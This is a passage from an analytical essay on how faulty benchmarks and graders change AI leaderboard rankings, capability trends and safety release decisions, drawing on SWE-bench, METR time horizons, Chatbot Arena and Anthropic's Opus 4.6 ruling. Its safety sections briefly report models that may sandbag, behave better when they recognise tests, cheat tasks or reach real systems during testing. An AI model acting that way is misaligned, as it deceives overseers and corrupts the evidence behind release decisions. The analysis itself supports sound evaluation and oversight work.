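Wrong keys also limit the score that a model can earn by being right. If 114 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly gets at most 97.9%. A model that scored 99% would have been marked wrong on only 54 questions, so its answers must match at least 60 of the wrong keys. It might be reproducing the question writers' misconceptions, but it more likely memorised the answers.

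## Which comparisons and trends survive

Correcting the known and suspected bad answer keys in MMLU would raise the scores of the 12 models in that study by 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the gap between any two of them would change by at most 2 points. A model that leads another by 5 points would still lead by at least 3.

A fault in an evaluation can undermine some of the claims based on it without affecting others. Most such claims are of four kinds. A level claim is about one model's score by itself, such as "this model passes 80% of the tasks". An order claim ranks one model above another. A trend claim describes change over time, and a composite claim relies on an index that combines several tests.

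### What each kind of claim needs

Let s be a model's published score and e the number of points a fault added to it (negative if the fault lowered it). The true score is then s − e.

The full error e counts against a claim about a model's absolute score. The claim that a model passes at least 75% of the tasks is still supported only if its score s minus e is at least 75%.

An order claim depends on the difference between two errors. If model A leads model B, the lead survives as long as

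s_A − s_B > e_A − e_B

A fault that raises the scores of models A and B by 10 points each doesn't change the gap between them, but one that raises only A's score, by 3 points, can reverse any lead B has of less than 3 points.

An error distorts a trend if it grows over time. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 70% in a year, but the answers had leaked. If the leak added 5 points at both dates, the rise is still 30 points. But if older models rarely looked for the answers and gained 2 points, while newer ones gained 12, the true scores rose from 38% to 58%, and a third of the reported improvement came from the leak. Cursor's audit suggests that the leaked commits in SWE-bench inflated newer models' scores more than older ones', although Datacurve's counts suggest the opposite.

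When an index is a weighted average, an error in one test's score changes the index by the error times the test's weight. With ten equally weighted benchmarks, a 14-point error in one changes the index by 1.4 points.

| Claim | Survives if | Fault most likely to overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The corrected score still meets the claim | Any fault that moves this model's score |
| Order | The lead exceeds the difference between the two errors | One that affects the two models unequally |
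| Trend | The error is about the same for old and new models | One that newer models exploit more |
| Composite | The margin exceeds the weighted errors, added up over all affected tests | One in a part that several of the tests share |

### Stricter tests on SWE-bench

The tests SWE-bench uses to judge repairs can be too weak. One task asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data, but the original test only covered points with both coordinates missing. An agent from IBM passed it with a repair that still crashed when only one coordinate was missing.

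Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write additional tests for such tasks. When an agent's repair and the official one behaved differently on the new tests, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the old tests had been inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the agents' 584 passes on those tasks, 92 were undeserved. The researchers also repaired the parser, the code that reads the test log to see which tests passed. It had misread entries that ran over two lines, for example. Together, the added tests and the repaired parser exposed 169 undeserved passes.

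They then recalculated the leaderboard of 15 December 2024, and 11 of its 45 agents (24.4%) changed rank. The scores before and after the correction suggest that the disruption was small. No agent lost more than 1.6 points, and only two of the 990 pairs of agents swapped places outright. One pair had been 0.4 points apart, or two tasks, and the other 0.2 points, or one task. The other changes in rank came from ties that formed or broke.

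Amazon's Q Developer Agent, for instance, had ranked first with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, so they tied at 53.6%.

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 agents changed rank. The largest lead that reversed was 1.3 percentage points, or four tasks.

These faults changed the ranking little because they affected all the agents in much the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the errors ranged from 0 to 1.6 points, so correcting them could not reverse a lead of more than 1.6 points. The scores themselves are less certain than the ranking, because Yu and colleagues looked only for undeserved passes, which meant their corrections could only lower scores, and they could write tests only for tasks that at least one agent had solved.

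### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Most of these had tests that required details missing from the task description. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair fails if the agent gives the function any other name.

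The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so it establishes only that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty.

The 82 faulty tasks are enough to undo some claims about a model's absolute level of ability. A model that failed all of them and fixed every bug in the other 418 tasks would have scored only 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so it didn't show that the best model couldn't fix about a fifth of these bugs.

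The audit also undermines claims about the most recent trend. In the six months before it, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of about 30 tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that was not explicit in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. The entire six-month gain could therefore have come from remembered details.

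It could also conceal a much larger improvement. If the old and new leaders both failed all 82 faulty tasks, failures on the other 418 fell by about two thirds, from about 44 to 14. The published scores are consistent with both explanations, so they are poor evidence for either.

Claims about the longer trend are more secure, because faulty tests alone can't explain the rise in scores. The best agent on the December 2024 leaderboard scored 55.0% and solved about 130 fewer tasks than the leader in early 2026. Even if all 82 faulty tasks had changed from failures to passes in that time, a gain of about 47 tasks would remain.

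Memorisation is harder to rule out, since a model can also memorise the fix for a sound task. To look for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and up to 15 turns to get task details out of three other models. The details it obtained are good evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions in training. They don't show how many points memorisation added in a normal test, or which of two closely ranked models gained more from it.

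Even a corrected score would need careful interpretation. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. This is mostly a problem of validity rather than compromise, but it limits the same claims about agents' absolute level of ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Human engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Again, nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely.

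The faults in SWE-Bench Pro can raise or lower scores. Overly strict tests and missing requirements cause undeserved failures, while weak tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. These figures differ by more than a factor of two, so nobody can simply subtract the undeserved passes from a model's score.

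The claim that models have improved on SWE-Bench Pro is much more robust. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 passes to 587. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks is 249. Even if the old model failed all of these and the new one passed them all, the pass count on the remaining 482 tasks would still have risen from 170 to 338, an increase of 35 percentage points.

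A more pessimistic estimate uses the results from Cursor's stricter harness, which removed the leaked commits and most of the web. Opus 4.8 lost about 103 passes there. If the model at 80.3% also got 103 of its passes from lookups, all on sound tasks, it would still be 65 tasks, or about 13 points, ahead of the old model. So there was almost certainly progress on this benchmark, provided the unflagged tasks are mostly sound and memorisation didn't add much. But the 57-point gain in eight months is not a reliable measure of how much progress there was.

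The July audit was about broken tasks, so it also does not weaken OpenAI's original reason for preferring SWE-Bench Pro. In February, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on it than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. The audit does, however, undermine the assumption that a benchmark with less contamination must be a better one.

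### Time horizons and the speed of progress

Many forecasts of AI progress use METR's time horizons, and METR describes their growth by a doubling time. If a fault multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, because each model is still the same multiple of its predecessors. If the factor is larger for newer models, growth looks too fast. In symbols, if the error itself grows by r doublings a day, then

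1/D_measured = 1/D_true + r

where D is the doubling time in days.

METR found an error of this kind in March 2026. The S-shaped curve that it fits to a model's results has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had also penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

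A curve that is too shallow overstates the horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones. Most of the tasks in METR's suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its curve starts at high success rates and falls to 50%. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its curve rises from low success rates to 50% as tasks get shorter, and if it is too shallow, it crosses 50% at too short a length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

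The correction must therefore lengthen the doubling time. METR's account of the fix gives no new figure, but it can be roughly estimated. Before the fix, the doubling time since 2024 was 88.6 days, or about 6.77 doublings in 600 days. A 20% cut in the horizon at the end of that period removes log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 doublings. That leaves 6.45 doublings in 600 days, a doubling time of about 93 days. If the oldest models' horizons also rose slightly, the doubling time would be a few days longer.

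METR had changed the trend by more than this in January, when it revised its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Change | Period | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Source |
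|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | METR |
| New task suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | METR |
| Removal of the penalty | Since 2024 | 89 days | About 93 days | Estimate above |

The choice of curve seems to matter less for the trend. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 fitted several kinds of curve to METR's data and got doubling times between 121 and 130 days. This is one person's reanalysis, so it deserves only modest weight, but it suggests that exponential growth isn't an artefact of METR's formula.

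### Forecasts that used the old horizons

The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* used values from before the correction. A tenfold increase each year corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, close to METR's old figure of 109. A correction of the size estimated above would reduce this to roughly ninefold growth, which still clearly supports the post's main claim that growth was much faster than the threefold annual rate seen before 2024.

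In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits her January 2026 forecast, a median guess that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, later corrected to about 12. Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

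The fix gives little reason to go back to the January forecast. At a doubling time of 89 days, the difference between 14.5 and 12 hours equals about 24 days of progress. Even at the much slower doubling time of 212 days from METR's original paper, a 12-hour horizon in early February would grow to 24 hours by early September. METR probably can't use its current tasks to test her new guess of 100 hours, since its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

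Claims about the absolute length of these horizons are weak with or without the bug. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and that allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower Opus 4.6's by 25% to 40%. The bug's 17% effect is small next to these uncertainties, which already made it a mistake to treat 14.5 hours as a precise figure.

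A compromised benchmark can still support some claims about which model is better. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years, but not over a few months. It points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model, was obviously more capable.

Overlapping intervals for two models' time horizons somewhat overstate the uncertainty in comparing them, because both models attempt the same tasks. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for their length, both horizons would be too high, and part of the error would cancel in the comparison. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the uncertainty in comparisons between models a bit below the uncertainty in their separate horizons. The reduction is small, so a lead of 20% between two frontier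 models still means very little.

### Indices and other composites

METR's suite combines tasks from three collections, and about 15% of the tasks are public. When METR excluded the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was mainly due to its high scores on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks that supplies only five of the suite's tasks.

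METR has no evidence that these tasks were compromised. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. But if these five of the 228 tasks had leaked, the leak could have accounted for most of that 40%. When a composite comes from a fitted curve, a few long tasks can determine where the curve crosses 50%, so the number of tasks in a component is a poor guide to its influence.

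A suspect benchmark's effect on an ordinary weighted average is easy to calculate, but even a small effect can change the ranking because the leads between models are often small too. Suppose an index averages five benchmarks. Model A scores 80 on the suspect one and 60 on each of the others, while model B scores 70 and 62. A leads by 64.0 to 63.6 on the full index, but B leads by 62 to 60 without the suspect benchmark.

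Maintainers usually want to replace a faulty benchmark rather than just remove it, which makes the result harder to interpret. If A scores 50 on the replacement and B scores 40, A again leads the new index, 58.0 to 57.6. But A leads only when the index includes either the faulty benchmark or its replacement, and the replacement may simply suit A better. Someone who compared only the old and new indices would miss this and conclude that the fault had made no difference to the order.

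If replacing a benchmark in an index changes the ranking, the old benchmark may have been wrong, or the new one may measure something different. Publishing a third version of the index, with neither benchmark in it, would let readers distinguish the two effects. METR's change of task suite created the same ambiguity. METR fixed or removed old tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, but it added 73 new tasks at the same time, so the faster trend can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

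Averaging benchmarks protects against a fault only if the fault is confined to one of them. If eight of ten benchmarks use the same harness, and a fault in it lowers one model's score by 5 points on each, that model's average falls by 4 points, compared with 0.5 if only one benchmark were affected.

### How few data points decide a ranking

An investigator who knows that some results are bad, but not which ones, can estimate how few data points they would have to remove to reverse the conclusion. The economist Rachael Meager and the statisticians Tamara Broderick and Ryan Giordano developed a general method for doing this. They found that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn the results of several influential economics papers.

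A few faulty tasks can reverse the order of two agents on the same benchmark. Amazon's agent originally passed 275 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and devlo passed 271. Removing five tasks that only Amazon's agent solved, or 1% of the benchmark, would put devlo ahead by 271 to 270. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 tasks, well over the five needed.

By contrast, a lead of 30 tasks would have survived the removal of any 26. Regrading tasks can shrink a lead more than removing them, because correcting one task can change the leader's pass to a fail and its rival's fail to a pass. A lead has to exceed 52 tasks to be safe from any regrading of 26.

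Rankings based on people's preferences need more work. On Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ so that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Removing a vote changes all the strengths slightly. Trying every combination of votes to remove is impractical, because there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose just two from the 57,477 in one of the arena's datasets.

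Broderick, Giordano and Meager's shortcut is to estimate each data point's influence, meaning how much the quantity of interest would change if that point counted slightly less. The analyst then removes the points that push hardest towards the original conclusion and fits the model again. If the conclusion reverses in the new fit, the reversal is certain. If it doesn't, removing some other small set of points might still reverse it.

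In a Bradley–Terry model, surprising results have the most influence, because a vote's pull on a model's estimated strength is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the predicted chance of winning. A loss pulls a model down by 0.95 units if the model had a 95% chance of winning, but by only 0.5 if the match was even.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applied this method to several such rankings. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. When a language model judged instead of people, changing first place required removing nine of 49,938 judgements. Another ranking was far more robust despite having much less data. Moving Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 required removing 92 of its 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%.

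The Chatbot Arena result mostly means that the top two models were practically tied, which is unsurprising because both were versions of GPT-4. The two votes may also have been honest. The fragility is a reason not to read anything into first place, but it isn't evidence that the other version was better.

Ordinary error bars can miss this problem. They often come from bootstrapping, which draws random samples from the existing votes and checks how much the ranking varies. The researchers found rankings in which bootstrapping gave one clear leader, but removing a small fraction of the data ended its sole lead. Bootstrapping is appropriate if the faults are random, as server errors might be. Removing the most influential points is better when somebody may have chosen which results to corrupt, since a person who wants to rig a public vote doesn't pick votes at random.

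### Are rankings good enough for rough use?

Some people will reasonably object that this precision is unnecessary, since most readers of a leaderboard only want to know roughly which models are good, and the corrections rarely change which models those are.

Considerable evidence suggests that rankings and long-run trends can survive flaws in a benchmark. UTBoost's corrections reversed the order of two of 990 pairs of agents, and neither reversal was among the top ten. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 also left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Critics of METR's time horizons tend to accept the long-run trend too. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, objects that the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood, contained only 14 tasks. A commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy but said the exponential growth was hard to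 dispute.

A high rank correlation can be misleading. Scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard ranged from 0.4% to 55.0%, and no plausible fault would have reversed the order of the top and bottom agents. Many pairs on a long leaderboard are also far apart, and they keep the correlation high even if the few close comparisons that people care about are unreliable.

The objection also fails when a fault affects some models more than others. Composer 2.5 dropped to last place in Cursor's stricter harness, and Grok 4.5 fell from first to eighth in Superconductor's tests, so the original rankings were not even roughly right for those two models.

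So using the scores for rough comparisons seems defensible when a fault affected all the models in similar ways, and when a lead is clearly larger than the spread of the errors. Considering only the faults UTBoost found, a company choosing a coding agent in December 2024 could safely have preferred one that scored 55% to one that scored 40%. It would have had no good reason to prefer Amazon's agent to devlo.

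## When the result supported a safety decision

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a mistake can affect people who have never heard of the test. By contrast, a company that picks the wrong coding agent because of a faulty leaderboard can switch to another one.

### From a test score to a release

Developers often set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Testing that directly would mean having the model do the whole job, so Anthropic gave it smaller research tasks. If a model fails tasks that an entry-level researcher can do, it is very probably below the threshold, and developers say the test has ruled the threshold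 out.

A model can pass the tasks in a safety evaluation and still be below the capability threshold. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a suite of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 rules out that a model has reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so the suite couldn't show that it was below the threshold, and Anthropic needed other evidence. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then made the decision.

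Developers also test how a model behaves, for example how often it helps with harmful requests. The release then depends on a finding that the model behaves well enough.

### Which errors are dangerous

Let T be the score below which a test rules out a threshold. With s again as the published score and e as the points a fault added to it, the finding holds if

s − e < T

When a safety decision rests on a score s below a threshold T, the direction of an error matters more than its size. If the fault inflated the score, the finding holds however large the error is, because the correct score is even lower than s. If the fault lowered the score, the finding holds only if the error is smaller than T − s.

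One of Anthropic's tests used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was half of them, or 22.5, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. If five of those passes had come from leaked fixes, its true average would be 16.24, even further below the threshold. But if the tests had rejected its correct fixes on two tasks in every run, its true average would be 23.24, and the finding that it fell below the threshold would be wrong.

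The second possibility is realistic. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, mostly tests that could reject correct work. At that rate, about seven of the 45 would be faulty, or more if hard tasks are faulty more often. The score is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Little depended on the score, since Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards required at that threshold.

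Developers who want to rule out a capability should be as suspicious of surprisingly low scores as of surprisingly high ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI uses results from tests like SWE-Bench Pro in its safety assessments. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on other tests. The gap may have several causes, but anyone who had concluded from the 31 that the agent was a weak programmer would probably have been wrong.

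Counting cheating runs as failures, as METR does, sensibly avoids giving a model undeserved credit. But a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should also check whether the finding holds when those runs count as successes. Counting them as successes instead of failures changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold.

Anthropic reduces the risk of underestimating a model by running most of its tests of autonomous research 30 times and usually reporting the best score. If a model answers correctly in three of 30 runs and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers at random, the chance that it rejects all three is 0.1%. Repeated runs don't protect against a grader that always rejects the same correct method.

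For tests of good behaviour, the dangerous errors are those that make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it acts harmfully in at most 1% of 1,000 test scenarios, and the grader records eight harmful acts, or 0.8%. If three of those acts were actually harmless, the true rate is 0.5% and the case for release is stronger. But if the model behaved well in 400 of the scenarios because it recognised them as tests, all eight harmful acts came from the other 600. That is a rate of 1.3%, which is over the limit.

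Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that a model could also underperform on purpose, for instance to improve its chances of deployment. A model that recognises tests may look both better behaved and less capable than it is, and both errors make it seem safer to release. An ordinary server fault can have the same effect if the grader counts an empty reply as a wrong answer in a capability test and as a refusal in a test of harmful requests.

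| Fault | Effect on the score | Safety finding | Finding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leak | Capability looks too high | Below the threshold | Better supported |
| Tests reject correct work | Capability looks too low | Below the threshold | Doubtful |
| Model underperforms on purpose | Capability looks too low | Below the threshold | Doubtful |
| Grader flags harmless acts | Behaviour looks too bad | Behaves well enough | Better supported |
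| Model behaves better because it recognises the test | Behaviour looks too good | Behaves well enough | Doubtful |

Inflated capability scores can do harm when a safety finding compares models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a leak inflated only the older models' scores, the new model's improvement would look too small. The policy also has a threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and inflated scores for older models would make progress look slower than it was.

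### When other evidence is enough

A safety decision can still be justified after a test fails if the other evidence is enough to support it. Anthropic's automated tests for biological weapons could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next threshold, so the company relied mainly on expert reviewers and trials with people. In one trial, participants with PhD-level expertise used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. They made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered the threshold within reach only if the average had been below 1.8.

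A leaked set of multiple-choice questions would not affect that count. The finding also has a wide margin, since about 73% of the recorded errors would have to be grading mistakes to bring the count from 6.6 down to Anthropic's threshold of 1.8. The margin would be narrower under the threshold of 4.5 errors used in earlier rounds of the trial, where 32% would have been enough.

The trial still depended on the automated tests to connect its results to the released model. The participants used an earlier version, trained without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic inferred from the tests that it was about as capable as the released one. If the tests were faulty, the trial would still be good evidence about the earlier version, but its relevance to the released model would be less certain. Tests on which strong models all score near the top are also a poor way to show that two versions are equally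 capable.

### How strong was the Opus 4.6 ruling?

Opus 4.6 had also passed most of the automated tests of autonomous research, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that threshold either. Anthropic based its ruling mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether, after three months of work on tools and scaffolding, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

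The staff's first answers were less clear. Eleven thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

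It was reasonable for Anthropic to follow up with the respondents who thought the threshold was within reach, but it describes no similar follow-up with the other 11, some of whom may have had too hard a threshold in mind. Following up with only the first group could only reduce the number who thought the threshold was within reach. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

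Even without these problems, 16 people is a small sample. If they had been a random sample of technical staff, a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff believing the model could do the job. Even their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity varied widely, from 30% to 700%.

On the other hand, the threshold requires a model to do all of an entry-level researcher's work, so to show that a model falls below it, a developer only has to find ordinary parts of the job that the model can't do. Anthropic's review of internal use found a significant number of real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Those failures seem stronger evidence than the survey count. Staff had also seen the model attempt longer and messier work than the benchmarks contain.

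The main weakness of this evidence is that better tools might remove some of the failures. In a test of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

The ruling was less vulnerable to faults in the automated tests. Anthropic found grading failures, problems with the format of submissions, and runs in which Opus 4.6 had broken a task's rules. It judged that these did not change its overall picture of the model, especially since it had not used the automated tests to rule out the threshold. That argument is good because the survey did not use the same graders. However, another passage in the system card calls one of the automated suites "load-bearing" for this threshold. The phrase may be left over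 from an earlier system card, but readers need to know which evidence a ruling depends on to judge later whether it still holds. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug its own test infrastructure, which raises a separate question about how far that infrastructure can be trusted.

The decision to release Opus 4.6 had better support than the ruling that the model had not crossed the threshold. If it had crossed, Anthropic's policy would have required a level of security that was already in place and a written case that the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals were acceptable. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard anyway and published it shortly after the launch. As long as the report's argument was sound, the release could be justified even if the ruling was wrong.

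An outside review later in the year gives some reason to doubt company judgements of this kind. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR, which had access to extensive private data, thinks those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review covered later models and a revised threshold, so it doesn't show that the February ruling was wrong.

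### What the rules say about reopening a decision

The most specific rule is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to write a Model Report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026.

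The measure's examples of such grounds include developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted". External validity means that a result carries over to other settings, so this phrase fits a model that behaves well only in tests better than it fits a broken grader. But the same clause covers developments that "for other reasons suggest that the systemic risk assessment conducted is materially inaccurate". That wording would include a grader that had hidden a dangerous capability.

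Signatories should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the EU's AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report without delay. The updated report must include a changelog of what changed and why. Measure 7.6 does not require a developer to withdraw the model in the meantime.

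Developers must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and must provide an update if one occurs. A developer could use this list to name the tests its decision depends on, much like writing down the support sets. This would make it harder for the developer to claim after a failure that the test had never mattered.

The code also helps the AI Office find faults itself. A Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have only a 41% chance of including a fault that affects a tenth of the runs, but the AI Office can ask for more.

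Anthropic's current framework has no equivalent rule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish a new analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or determines that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. Finding a fault in an evaluation is not one of those conditions. If Anthropic discovered a fault just after publishing a Risk Report, it could wait up to six months to address the problem without breaking the policy's timetable.

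Each Risk Report must also state whether decisions to deploy models internally between reports still seem reasonable in light of new information, which could include evidence that a test was faulty. The policy doesn't explicitly require the same for public releases.

OpenAI's rule is harder to state because its framework is changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds. A clear rule on failed evaluations would be a useful addition.

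GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that build on company frameworks like these. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so if a framework omits something, the law may not require it either. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept citing a test it knew to be broken might violate that ban, but the ban does not require the developer to test again.

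Published cases of a developer reopening a safety finding because an evaluation failed are hard to find. The changelog for the Opus 4.6 system card corrects several capability scores but no safety ruling. The closest case involves a failed safeguard. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result in August 2026, but the verdict had been public for about six months by then.

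### Should a failed test trigger a pause?

Some people may prefer a simple rule under which a developer suspends a model whenever a test behind its release turns out to be compromised, and restores it only after a new test. The argument is that the developer would not have released the model without the evidence from the original test, so it should not keep the model available after losing that evidence. An automatic rule also takes the decision away from a company that loses money during a pause, and gives that company a reason to keep its logs and maintain backup tests.

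The simplest objection to such a rule is that it ignores the direction of the error. It would suspend a model whose capability scores turned out to be too high, even though that discovery makes the model look less dangerous. It would also suspend a model when independent evidence was enough to support its release.

Another objection is that developers, who find many of the faults in their own evaluations, would look less carefully if each discovery could take a product off the market. Outsiders could also leak test items to force a competitor's model offline.

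A pause might also be long, because the fault may stop the testing. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" after a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach real systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If a release had depended on repeating one of those tests, it would have had to wait at least that long.

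In its policy, Anthropic makes a broader argument against pausing alone. It says that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument against a long halt to development, but a much weaker one against retesting one model for a few weeks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in 2026. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes Anthropic's decision to delay its new models by six weeks, which the company says was unrelated to any incident. Developers can evidently manage delays of this length, although withdrawing a model that customers already use would be more disruptive than delaying a new one.

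The disagreement can be put as a comparison. Let p be the probability that a sound test would have put the model over the threshold, H the expected weekly harm from running such a model without the safeguards it needs, and C the weekly cost of a pause. A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

An automatic rule pauses the model even when p is tiny, but a discretionary rule leaves the estimates of p and H to the developer, who has an interest in keeping them low.

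A narrower automatic rule seems better than either. It would require a developer to pause if the fault could have made the model look safer than it is, the largest possible correction would move the score across the threshold, and no support set recorded before the release remained intact. An outsider can check all three conditions from the published scores and the list of supports, without estimating H. A developer that already had the safeguards required by the higher threshold could avoid the pause. Under this rule, a fault in the 45-task coding test would not have suspended Opus 4.6, even though two wrongly rejected tasks could have reversed the result.

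## When a breach discredits the evaluator or the model under test

A claim tested with a sound harness is still supported when a different harness fails. But if the same people built both and were careless with one, they may have been careless with the other.

Here, a "source" is whoever or whatever the results come from: a testing firm, a developer, or the model itself. The argument for extending distrust from one result to a source's other results is:

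1. Unreliable sources have more breaches than reliable ones.
2. So a breach is evidence that its source is unreliable.
3. An unreliable source is more likely to have got its other results wrong.
4. So a breach in one evaluation lowers trust in the source's other results, including those that did not use the faulty part.

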